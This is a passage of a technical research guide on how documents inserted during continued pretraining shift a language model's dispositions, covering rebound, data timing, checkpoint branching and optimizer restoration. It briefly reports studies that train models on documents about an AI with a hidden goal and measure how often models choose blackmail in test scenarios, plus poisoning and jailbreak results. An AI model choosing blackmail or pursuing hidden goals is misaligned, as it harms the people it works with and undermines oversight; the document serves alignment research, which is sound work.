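As D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

### The experiments on elasticity

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets and saved each model after every third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones ("forward") and later versions on answers from earlier ones ("inverse"). Inverse training had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from substantial (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The consistency is impressive, but training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If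 the earlier versions gave more predictable answers, the same pattern would appear without any resistance.

The rebound experiments are more relevant to continued pretraining. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews in one task, safe answers in another), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training began with better scores and lost them faster. The decline then slowed and levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state.

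A faster fall from a higher starting point isn't enough to establish rebound, because larger effects would also shrink faster in absolute terms if each further batch removed a fixed share of the remaining effect. The more distinctive finding is that models with more positive training ended up with worse scores than those with less, since ordinary forgetting would bring the scores together but not make them cross.

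Rebound grew with model size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues also observed it at 72 billion. It also grew with pretraining volume across checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and again in a set from 0.1 to 1 trillion. In both cases, more rebound means a steeper initial decline followed by a flatter one. Larger models might also decline steeply because they need fewer negative examples to learn. Reversing the experiment, with negative examples first and positive ones second, gave the same pattern, so the effect isn't specific to bad behaviour.

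### Limits of the theory

The compression argument doesn't account for the order of training data, which is its most serious limitation for predicting a continued run. It describes a model that fits all its data jointly, and a joint fit is the same whichever dataset came first. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a billion tokens at the end of training have more influence than a billion at the start.

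It also measures influence by total size. Most of a 25-trillion-token corpus isn't about how AI systems behave, and it isn't clear that recipes and football reports reduce the influence of the documents that are. If only text on the same subject matters, k could be several orders of magnitude smaller.

The derivation assumes that the datasets are statistically independent and that their branch probabilities follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with identical parameters. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. They also define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse. The theorem therefore supports the relative size of the two changes better than their direction. Most of the evidence comes from the experiments, all of which used fine-tuning on a few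 thousand examples rather than continued pretraining on hundreds of millions of tokens.

### Early influence and late influence

Elasticity seems to conflict with the finding that documents inserted late in training moved base models further than documents present throughout. If pretraining dominates, it is unclear why the last billion tokens should matter so much.

The two findings apply to different points in training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, measured both in one experiment. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. They used the music data exactly once for each model, but varied the share included in pretraining from none to all. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the lowest loss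 on music immediately after that stage. After the chemistry stage, models that had been trained on some of the music data during pretraining had lower loss on music.

When Feng and colleagues ran the second stage until the model stopped improving, the share of music data in early training made almost no difference to the loss immediately afterward, but it still made a clear difference after further training on chemistry. Early exposure also helped when they used instruction data instead of music, and in models with 1 billion parameters.

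Their explanation uses a simplified linear network, in which a feature absent at the start of the second stage stays absent. A model exposed to music data early has developed features specific to music. A model without that exposure can fit the music data only by altering features it also uses for other text, and the chemistry stage overwrites those shared features. Real networks can form new features late, so the difference between the two models is smaller in practice than the theorem implies.

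The transfer ratio should therefore depend on when the measurement takes place. Let C(m) and F(m) be the continued and from-scratch effects after every model has trained on m further tokens of unrelated data, and let

R(m) = C(m) / F(m).

Recency should make R(0) large, and poorer retention should make R(m) fall as m grows. Tice and colleagues' results for aligned documents fit this pattern, since the advantage of inserting them late disappeared in post-training. Their results for misaligned documents don't fit, because forgetting alone would shrink the from-scratch effect towards zero, not reverse it.

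Evidence on safety data suggests that the earliest start isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals either at the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it. Before any further fine-tuning, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models under ordinary text generation. Timing made the clearest difference after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, where starting at around 20% worked best. Each intervention continued to the end of pretraining, so an earlier start also meant more safety data. But more data did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing had an effect of its own.

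Early text can also make later learning harder. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters learned English less well in the second half of training if the first half had been code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The corpus changed completely and the models were short of capacity, so the result may not apply to a subtle change in documents about AI.

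### Heavily trained models

Modern base models have trained on far more text per parameter than most of the models in these experiments. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, examines how this affects later training. They fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier relative of OLMo 2, on conversation data. The base model improved steadily with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. It performed at roughly the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion.

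Those checkpoints came from one run and had different learning rates when Springer and colleagues started from them. To remove this difference, they pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. For a given amount of noise, the damage to the model's predictions grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, which they call progressive sensitivity. Eventually the extra damage outweighs the gains from the extra pretraining.

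A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose that pretraining learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, and that noise of variance γ² then disturbs the weights of a network with d dimensions. Learning the nth feature, with strength σₙ, changes the final loss by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

Strong features are worth having. Once σₙ falls below 2dγ², each new feature adds more fragility than predictive power.

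Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the sensitivity to learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining. In two models that kept the rate constant for most of the run, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the decay began and then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They describe this evidence as correlational. Token count may still have an effect, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all ended at a rate of zero and still differed in sensitivity.

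It is uncertain how far this applies to current models. OLMo-1B showed the problem beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Nobody has shown that tokens per parameter is the right measure, so these figures justify caution but don't establish a threshold.

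Sensitivity is how much existing ability each update destroys, whereas loss of plasticity can make a long-trained model slower to learn new data. A heavily trained model could have both problems. Sensitivity matters for measuring dispositions because a damaged model tends to answer two-option questions at random. If a model chooses the misaligned option 10% of the time before training on misaligned documents and 20% afterwards, it may have become more inclined to misbehave, or just worse at understanding the scenarios. Training another copy on aligned documents helps to distinguish these explanations, since damage moves both models towards 50%. Testing with two-option questions of similar length and difficulty that are unrelated to AI conduct also helps.

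### Testing whether the effect reverts

The rebound experiments trained models on the opposite behaviour, so a falling score could mean that the model was returning to its pretrained state or that it was learning the negative examples. Training on neutral data separates these two explanations. After the continued run, researchers can train the treated and sham models on the same ordinary text, in the same order, with no documents about AI, and measure both models several times, for example after 10%, 50% and 100% of the intervention's token count. The gap between the two models' scores at each point is C(m).

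If the gap closes, the documents produced a temporary shift. If it shrinks and then stabilizes, the stable gap is a better estimate of what would survive post-training than the gap measured on the last day of the run.

Running two doses makes the test more informative. Under ordinary forgetting, the large and small effects should lose about the same proportion in log-odds over the same amount of text, whereas under rebound the larger effect should lose a greater proportion. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later theory of rebound, adds that the strength of rebound depends on how narrow the target distribution is, so the two doses should contain the same mix of topics and document types.

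Training on neutral text won't reproduce everything that post-training does. Reinforcement learning or safety data may train the model directly against the disposition, so an effect that survives a billion tokens of web text can still disappear in post-training. But a model that loses the effect after training on web text alone is unlikely to recover it in post-training, so the web-text test, which needs relatively little compute, can come first.

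## Choosing the checkpoint to branch from

Testing for reversion shows whether the effect of late documents lasts, but not what the same documents would have done earlier in training. To find that out, a researcher has to branch, which means starting several runs with different data from one intermediate checkpoint. This is possible only if the developer has published intermediate checkpoints. Branching earlier lets the researcher change more of the original training, but the runs take more compute.

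### The available starting points

The table uses the schedule of Tice and colleagues' models, with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. Runs from intermediate checkpoints continue to the end of midtraining. Post-training adds the same amount to every row.

| Starting point | Original training that the run replaces | Compute, as a share of a full run | Text the checkpoint has already trained on |
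|---|---|---|---|
| Finished base model | None (it adds 1 billion tokens) | 0.2% | All of it |
| Before midtraining | Midtraining | 9% | All the pretraining text |
| Halfway through pretraining | Half of pretraining, all of midtraining | 55% | 250 billion tokens |
| 5% into pretraining | Nearly all | 95% | 25 billion tokens |

Starting from the finished base model takes the least compute. But its learning rate has already decayed, so the researcher has to raise it again, which adds a learning-rate cycle that no from-scratch run has.

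Starting before midtraining avoids this. The altered documents enter a stage the model would have gone through anyway, on its usual schedule, and the sham run is ordinary midtraining. The checkpoint also hasn't trained on the instruction data and reasoning traces that many developers add in midtraining. But it has already trained on nearly all the web text about AI that the finished model has.

Only an early checkpoint lets researchers change most of what the model learns about a subject. Continuing from there to the end of training takes almost as much compute as training from scratch. Stopping after a few hundred steps takes very little compute, but the resulting model is too weak for most tests of dispositions.

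Branching as early as midtraining doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In Tice's post-trained models, adding aligned documents during midtraining reproduced the from-scratch effect less well than continuing to train the finished model on a denser mix of them. Adding misaligned documents produced an effect with the wrong sign from either starting point. If the from-scratch result is right, the last 9% of training was too late to reproduce it.

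### How well later checkpoints learn

If late checkpoints respond less to new text, branching from one will understate an effect even when everything else matches. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared checkpoints from across the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each checkpoint on about 205,000 biomedical texts, to which they added 130 passages about invented entities, repeated ten times each. Later checkpoints learned less about the invented entities and lost more of their accuracy on six general benchmarks. The earliest checkpoints learned well but were weak models to begin with, so checkpoints from about halfway finished with the best scores on both measures. The pattern held for several batch sizes and learning rates.

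Kim and colleagues explain this through the feed-forward layers, which compute

FFN(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V.

The output is a weighted sum of the rows of V, which they treat as stored memories. Let pᵢ be the average weight on row i, scaled so that the weights in a layer sum to 1. The "knowledge entropy" of the layer is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is high when the model uses many rows and low when it relies on a few. H fell throughout pretraining, and its correlation with learning was 0.94. If new text mostly changes the few rows in heavy use, it will overwrite what they already hold. As a test, Kim and colleagues scaled up the weights feeding the less active half of the rows in the final checkpoint. It then learned more and forgot less, but still did worse than the halfway checkpoint.

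Another experiment found no such decline. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed OLMo's pretraining after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They replaced small parts of the original batches with invented passages, then measured how much the probability of the correct answers rose within 50 steps. The rise was about the same at all three points, including when they used one constant learning rate throughout, except at the earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, which learned erratically. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain amount of training before it can learn facts stably, and that smaller models may need more.

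The two results are compatible. Chang's models continued on their usual text and were measured right after each passage, whereas Kim's moved to a new corpus and were measured at the end. A late checkpoint may therefore learn from a single document as readily as an earlier one, but lose more of it when the surrounding text changes too. The resumed Pythia poisoning runs also showed little difference between starting points, and their success was measured right after the poisoned batches. This is another reason for a study that branches late to keep most of the surrounding text similar to the original.

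Raising the share of altered text does not always make up for a late start. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* varied both the share of code and when it entered a run of 128 billion tokens. High shares worked well when code entered early, but lower shares worked better when it entered late, so more code at the end could not replace an early start. Those models had to learn a distant domain, however, and Tice's dense continued run with aligned documents suggests that a higher share can compensate when the model only has to shift an existing tendency.

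### Starting after post-training

Some researchers start even later, from the released assistant, to avoid repeating post-training. Nutter and colleagues tested the consequences on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after each post-training stage. They trained small add-on matrices at several of these checkpoints, using documents about an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare, and then added each set to the final assistant.

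To check for damage, they asked the model to choose between pairs of items from a list of 500 and measured the average strength of its preferences, |2P − 1|, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. The unmodified assistant scored 61%. It scored 63% with matrices trained on the checkpoint from before post-training, and between 32% and 44% with matrices trained on later checkpoints. But the matrices from before post-training produced a weaker version of the intended behaviour, scoring 42 out of 100, compared with 57 for those trained on the final assistant.

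The difference was larger with full training of Qwen3-14B. The assistant solved 92% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when the documents came before post-training, but only 3% when they came after. A control without the documents solved 82%. Continuing to pretrain an assistant can therefore change much more than the disposition under study.

Adding a weight change learned on the base model to the finished assistant avoids much of this damage, but it also leaves out any influence post-training would have had on the effect. Nutter and colleagues compared the two routes on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using documents based on a constitution for AI. The model chose blackmail in 32.5% of test runs after midtraining on the documents followed by full post-training, compared with 45% for the control. Adding the weight change after post-training instead lowered the rate to 0.2%, a reduction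 more than three times as large. The shortcut is useful for screening documents, but not for estimating how much of an effect will remain after post-training.

### Swapping pronouns at the end of training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, with a checkpoint every 2.1 billion tokens. They used it for an early branching experiment on gender bias, in which they repeated the end of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens (7% of training) for the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

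The study measured bias with its own version of WinoBias and with CrowS-Pairs. In the WinoBias task, the model chooses which pronoun goes with an occupation in a sentence. A score of 1 means it always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

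Bias scores on both WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs fell at every model size. On WinoBias, the largest model moved from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models changed most, though they also started with more bias. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, hardly changed. The CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues do not say whether the model's bias was changing or the test is unreliable.

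A model trained on feminine pronouns might answer "her" more often. If the test has about as many female-stereotyped occupations as male-stereotyped ones, this alone would pull the WinoBias score towards 0.5 without weakening any particular association. That shift wouldn't easily push the score below 0.5, so the result for the largest model is the most convincing.

These models trained for 300 billion tokens on a version of the dataset with near-duplicates removed, which had 207 billion tokens. The second pass therefore began about 69% of the way through training, before either intervention, so the models had already trained on all of the altered text with its original pronouns. At least on these tests, training on the swapped text late in the run overrode what the models had learned from the original. The transfer ratio is unknown because there was no from-scratch run on swapped text.

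### Editing the batch in which a behaviour appears

Nadkarni and colleagues went to the other end of training. Their recipe in *Rewriting History* has three stages:

1. Select test items on which the model shows the behaviour at a particular checkpoint.
2. Find documents related to those items in the text just before that checkpoint.
3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the previous checkpoint, and retrain.

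The experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. A fact counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly and kept doing so until a set later point. At least 80% of the facts learned by this definition had been learned by step 4,000 in the smaller model and step 3,000 in the larger one, so the interventions took place at those points, over stretches of 150 or 500 steps.

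The gender-bias study used WinoBias sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions. Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned a profession for which the model showed bias, with separate experiments for male- and female-stereotyped professions. The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but under 1% of tokens, and they reduced the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in both models and both directions. This design does more than the Pythia experiment to rule out a general preference for one pronoun, but some conditions had few test items, one of them only 18 sentence pairs.

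For more complex facts, they used questions from MMLU and two science tests, OpenBookQA and SciQ. They ran a keyword search to find the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question and replaced those documents with unrelated ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions that the original checkpoint had answered correctly.

| Test and model | Rerun on original text | Matched documents removed | Most common answer |
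|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 27.6 |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 25.0 |

Removing the matched documents always lowered accuracy but left it 20 to 49 points above the score from always giving the most common answer, so the behaviour persisted, as it had with the simpler facts about capitals. Removing twice as many documents per question made little difference in exploratory runs. The search was also imprecise. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to check samples of the matched documents, and it rated only 10% to 61% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and search method.

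The questions were selected because the original checkpoint answered them all correctly, yet reruns on the same text in the same order lost 10 to 22 points (first column of figures). This matters for any branching study, because a researcher who compared the edited run with the published checkpoint would have counted that loss as an effect of the edit.

Branching within the first few thousand steps is not enough to make removal work if the edit covers only one batch. Researchers studying removal have to edit all the text after the branch and choose a checkpoint early enough that little relevant text comes before it.

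### Safety data from 0%, 20% or 60% of training

Sam and colleagues' study of safety data is the closest test of how much is lost by starting late, because they ran all their training runs to completion. They trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models that received safety data starting from one of these three points, and a fourth that received no safety data and trained only on text already judged safe.

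In one version of the safety data, Sam and colleagues scattered a special marker through harmful examples. The marker allows a safety-aware generation method that keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. They tested each model with this method and with ordinary sampling.

| Measurement | Start with the best result |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
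| Post-trained model, ordinary sampling | 20% or 60% |
| After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, ordinary sampling | About 20% |
| All three stages, safety-aware sampling | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak prompts, ordinary sampling | No clear difference |
| Optimised jailbreak prompts, safety-aware sampling | 20% or 60% |
| Separation of safe and unsafe text by a linear probe | 0% |

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, separated safe from unsafe text best when the safety data had been present from the start, especially with the markers.

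With ordinary sampling, starting late made results no worse and may have improved them. But it left the model less able to distinguish harmful text internally and to use the marker. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues found that models trained with preference labels used a marker better if they had trained with it throughout. A disposition that depends on telling two kinds of text apart probably requires branching from an earlier checkpoint than a simple shift in behaviour does.

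The capability scores allow a rough calculation of the transfer ratio. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model without safety data scored 6.0%, and the models whose safety data started at 0%, 20% and 60% scored 12.7%, 10.0% and 5.8%. The gain from starting at 20% was 0.60 of the gain from starting at 0%, and starting at 60% brought no gain. On GSM8K, the ratios for starting at 20% and 60% were 0.48 and 0.24. The other five tests showed small or inconsistent differences, so these figures are only suggestive.

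The altered mixture covered 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of training, depending on the starting checkpoint. The TriviaQA gain fell faster than the token count, which hints that starting late reduces the gain for some reason besides the smaller number of tokens.

Sam's models had trained only on text judged safe before the safety data was introduced, whereas a typical released base model has already trained on harmful text. This limits how far the results apply to released models, and starting at 60% may be harder in practice than it was in these experiments.

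### A rule for choosing

Some behaviours may hardly depend on the branch point. Biderman and colleagues found that the passages the largest Pythia model had memorised word for word were spread evenly through its training data. Other behaviours form at a particular time during training. In Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on questions about a term began to correlate with how often the term appeared in the data only after 45% of training.

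Before training anything, a researcher can run the planned test on about ten published checkpoints to see when the behaviour appears. The branch should come before that point if the study is about removing the behaviour or how early exposure shapes it. If the aim is to add a behaviour and measure it in an assistant, the checkpoint before midtraining is a sensible default. The finished base model is acceptable when the developer has released nothing earlier, and the released assistant is the last resort.

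When branching from the right checkpoint requires too much compute, training a smaller model is often a better choice. Training Pythia-6.9B took 33,500 A100 GPU-hours, so repeating its last 21% would take about 7,000. Training Pythia-1.4B from scratch took 7,120. For a question about early data, the full run of the smaller model is more informative, because a late branch of the larger model leaves its early training unchanged.

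### Branching at two points

Running the same intervention from two checkpoints gives some indication of how much the starting point matters. Let s be the fraction of training completed at the branch and C(s) the effect at the end of the run, so that C(0) is the from-scratch effect F. If C changed in a straight line with s, two branches at s₁ and s₂ would give

F ≈ C(s₁) + k·[C(s₁) − C(s₂)], where k = s₁ / (s₂ − s₁).

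If each effect has an independent error of σ, the error of this estimate is σ·√((1 + k)² + k²).

| Branch points | Compute for both treated runs, as a share of a full run | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 100% | 1.6σ |
| 50% and 90% | 60% | 2.6σ |
| 80% and 90% | 30% | 12σ |

The first pair takes as much compute as training from scratch, which would give F directly. The last takes much less compute but is nearly useless for estimating the size of the effect. Tice's results for aligned documents show how large the error can be. The late runs began at 500 and 550 billion tokens and had effects of −10.7 and −19.7 points in post-trained models. With k equal to 10, the formula predicts a from-scratch effect of +79 points, but the measured effect was −21.7. Part of the error comes from the very different shares of synthetic text in the two runs, so a proper check should keep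 the share constant.

There is also little reason to expect the results to follow a straight line. In Sam's experiment, safety under ordinary sampling was best for starts in the middle, so extrapolating a line from the results at 20% and 60% could easily give the wrong value for 0%.

The check is more useful as a test of stability, with branches as far apart as the budget allows. If the effect has the same sign and a similar size when branching at 50% and 90% of training, it probably doesn't depend strongly on when in training the documents appear, though the first half remains untested. If the effect shrinks or changes sign with earlier branches, the researcher should report it as an effect of late data and not use it to estimate F.

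## Restoring data order, optimizer state and schedule

A run that branches from an intermediate checkpoint should repeat the rest of the original run, changing only the data. Loading the weights isn't enough. If the learning rate is wrong or the optimizer starts with its running averages reset to zero, the resumed run will also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the altered documents. The sham run has the same faults, so they partly cancel in the continued effect C. But they can change how much the documents affect the model, and they make it hard to use the developer's later checkpoints for comparison.

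### The training state

| What to restore | What goes wrong without it | How long the disturbance lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at full precision | A small rounding error at the start | Usually negligible |
| Optimizer averages | The first updates are too large | Tens of steps, or thousands with some settings |
| Position in the shuffled data | The model repeats some text or skips it | The whole run |
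| Batch size and packing of documents | The same text produces more or fewer updates, and sequences have different contents | The whole run |
| Learning rate at that step | Every update has the wrong size | The whole run |
| Number format | Small updates may disappear | The whole run |
| Software version and division of work among GPUs | Slightly different rounding | It grows with every step |

Some training programs save their position in the data, while others calculate it. In MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline*, for example, the random seed and step number determine which text comes next, so a resumed run needs no saved position. Exact order is essential for editing the text that a model originally saw between two checkpoints, as Nadkarni and colleagues did. It matters less for an intervention that only adds documents, because the remaining training data can be any unseen text from the same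 mixture, provided that the treated and sham runs both use it.

Packing is easier to get wrong. Training programs usually join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, so deleting one 700-token document shifts all the later text by 700 tokens and changes every later sequence. A researcher can avoid this by replacing each deleted document with another of exactly the same length in tokens, cut or extended where necessary.

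The learning rate depends on the planned length of the original run, which may be longer than the actual one. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe a cosine schedule for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. After a warmup of 2,000 steps, and ignoring that warmup, the rate at token count t is roughly

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

where η_max is 0.0003 and η_min is a tenth of that. They set T to 5 trillion tokens but stopped pretraining after about 3.9 trillion. At 2 trillion tokens the rate was about 0.00021, whereas someone who assumed a 4-trillion-token schedule would get 0.00017. By the end of pretraining the original rate was 0.000061, twice what the wrong schedule gives. The configuration file is a safer guide than the token count on a model's web page.

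The number format of the weights matters because updates are tiny. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00003 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. Training programs normally avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, often in the same files as the optimizer state. Checkpoints converted for ordinary use may contain only the 16-bit version. A researcher with only that version should convert it to 32 bits before resuming, which won't recover the lost digits but will let later updates accumulate properly.

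### How long a missing optimizer state matters

For each weight θ with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages and uses them to set the update:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here m̂ and v̂ are the averages after a correction for having started at zero, and ε is a very small constant. On the first step after a reset, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so every weight moves by almost exactly η, however noisy its gradient is. In ordinary training, positive and negative gradients partly cancel in m. For a weight whose gradient is pure noise, the typical update is only

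η · √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) ≈ 0.23η when β₁ = 0.9.

The first update after a reset is therefore more than four times its normal size. Updates are still about 40% larger than normal after 10 steps and 13% larger after 20, if v is reasonably accurate by then.

The old values of v take longer to fade. After n steps, their share of the average is β₂ⁿ. With β₂ = 0.95, that is 0.6% after 100 steps. With the common default of 0.999, the share is still 90% after 100 steps and takes about 3,000 steps to fall to 5%. The oversized first updates can affect the weights for longer than the old values remain in the average, because later training doesn't automatically undo them.

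In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) compared loading the optimizer state with starting it afresh. They took a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens and continued pretraining it for 300 billion more. Evaluation accuracy differed negligibly between the two, and they expect their findings to hold for people who don't have the original state.

That is reassuring for long runs, but it is weak evidence about runs of a few hundred steps, for three reasons. First, Parmar and colleagues trained for about 63,600 steps (300 billion tokens, in batches of 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens). With their β₂ of 0.95, the averages had recovered within 100 steps, which is less than 0.2% of that run but two-fifths of the 240-step run that Tice and colleagues used, and all of a 100-step run. Second, Parmar and colleagues started at a tenth of the model's peak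 learning rate, which made the oversized updates small in absolute terms. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining normally has a higher rate. Third, they measured accuracy on general benchmarks, and a short run could distort a disposition without changing those scores.

If the original optimizer state isn't available, a researcher can approximate it by running the model on the 100 batches just before the checkpoint with the learning rate set to zero. The weights stay fixed while m and v accumulate realistic values. This works well for β₂ = 0.95 but would take thousands of steps for β₂ = 0.999. The researcher can also load an earlier checkpoint, reset the optimizer there and train on the original data up to the branch point. Either way, the altered documents should enter only after m and v have settled.

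### What the open suites release

| Suite | Training data | Exact order | Intermediate checkpoints | Optimizer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Yes, already tokenised | Yes, with a script to rebuild the batches | 154 per model | At all 154 steps for the 1B model; check for other sizes |
| First OLMo models | Yes | Yes, as an index file for each pass | Over 500, at intervals of 1,000 steps | Yes, though some files went missing for a time |
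| OLMo 2 | Yes | Yes, from the data files and configurations | Thousands across the family | Yes for the 7B model; check for other sizes |
| Olmo 3 | Yes, including the final mixtures | Rebuild from the mixtures and training scripts, then test | All of them | Check the original-format files |

According to EleutherAI's instructions for Pythia, as copied by Ecosyste.ms in March 2025, only the final optimizer state of each model was available to download, and researchers had to request the others by email. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* now offers the complete state for all 154 saved steps of that model. EleutherAI had held states back because of their size. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the optimizer's two averages and the 32-bit weights take about 82 gigabytes per checkpoint, or nearly 13 terabytes for 154 checkpoints.

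*OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first models, describes tools for finding which text a model saw at each step. The Ai2 instructions from that period list separate files for the weights, optimizer and trainer in every checkpoint. Those files later disappeared. An Ai2 developer explained in *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)* (rahuln, 2025), a discussion on the project's GitHub page, that someone had deleted them by mistake. The developer restored the first five checkpoints about two weeks later. Anyone planning a long study should download the states at the start.

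According to Ai2's *OLMo* repository, OLMo 2 has checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. But Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found only six before step 30,000 in the main run of the 1-billion-parameter model. Ai2 has since released an extra early run from the same initial weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to 36,000. Nadkarni and colleagues needed more frequent checkpoints, so they retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch for 10,000 steps and saved it every 500.

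The finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model is an average of three midtraining runs, so it has no optimizer state of its own. The 1-billion-parameter model is the last checkpoint of one midtraining run. Ai2 also released the other two runs, which used different data orders. Without any new training, comparing all three on the planned test gives a first estimate of how much data order alone can change the result.

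Ai2 has released both the tokens it used to train Olmo 3 and the larger pools it drew them from. A researcher needs the training tokens themselves, because the mixture may repeat some documents. The training scripts are also public, in the code that Ai2 (2025) maintains for its newer models. Configuration files for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models don't work with this code, according to the copy of its instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *OLMo-core*, so those models require the older trainer. Ai2 also calls K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, fully open, but that label doesn't guarantee that optimizer states are available.

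### Bookkeeping for Pythia

Pythia's regular schedule makes the arithmetic simple. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

- **Tokens per step:** 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152.
- **Full run:** 143,000 steps, or 299.9 billion tokens.
- **Position at step 71,000:** 148.9 billion tokens, just under half of the run.
- **Next 100 steps:** 209.7 million tokens.
- **Sequences in those steps:** numbers 72,704,000 to 72,806,399 in the shuffled data, counting from zero.

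Replacing ten sequences in every batch would change about 1% of the text, and over 100 steps the model would train on about 2.0 million altered tokens. In the version of the data without near-duplicates, the first pass ends at about step 98,700, so a run from step 71,000 would still be in the first pass. If the researcher changed only those 100 batches and then continued to the end, the model would later train on some of the replaced text in its original form.

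A laboratory with fewer GPUs can keep the batch size by processing each batch in portions:

sequences per batch = GPUs × sequences per GPU at once × number of portions.

The original run of the 2.8-billion-parameter model used 64 GPUs, each processing 16 sequences at a time with one accumulation step, for a batch of 1,024 sequences. Eight GPUs can reach the same total with 8 sequences each and 16 accumulation steps. In both cases, the optimizer updates the weights once per batch, after the last accumulation step.

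A checkpoint's step label doesn't always match the number of steps taken. Three of the earliest Pythia models, now marked "v0", used batches twice as large as the other models and took half as many steps. EleutherAI doubled their labels to match the other models' token counts, so the checkpoint labeled "step1000" was saved after 500 steps. A schedule set from that label would resume at the wrong step.

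### Testing the resumed run on unmodified data

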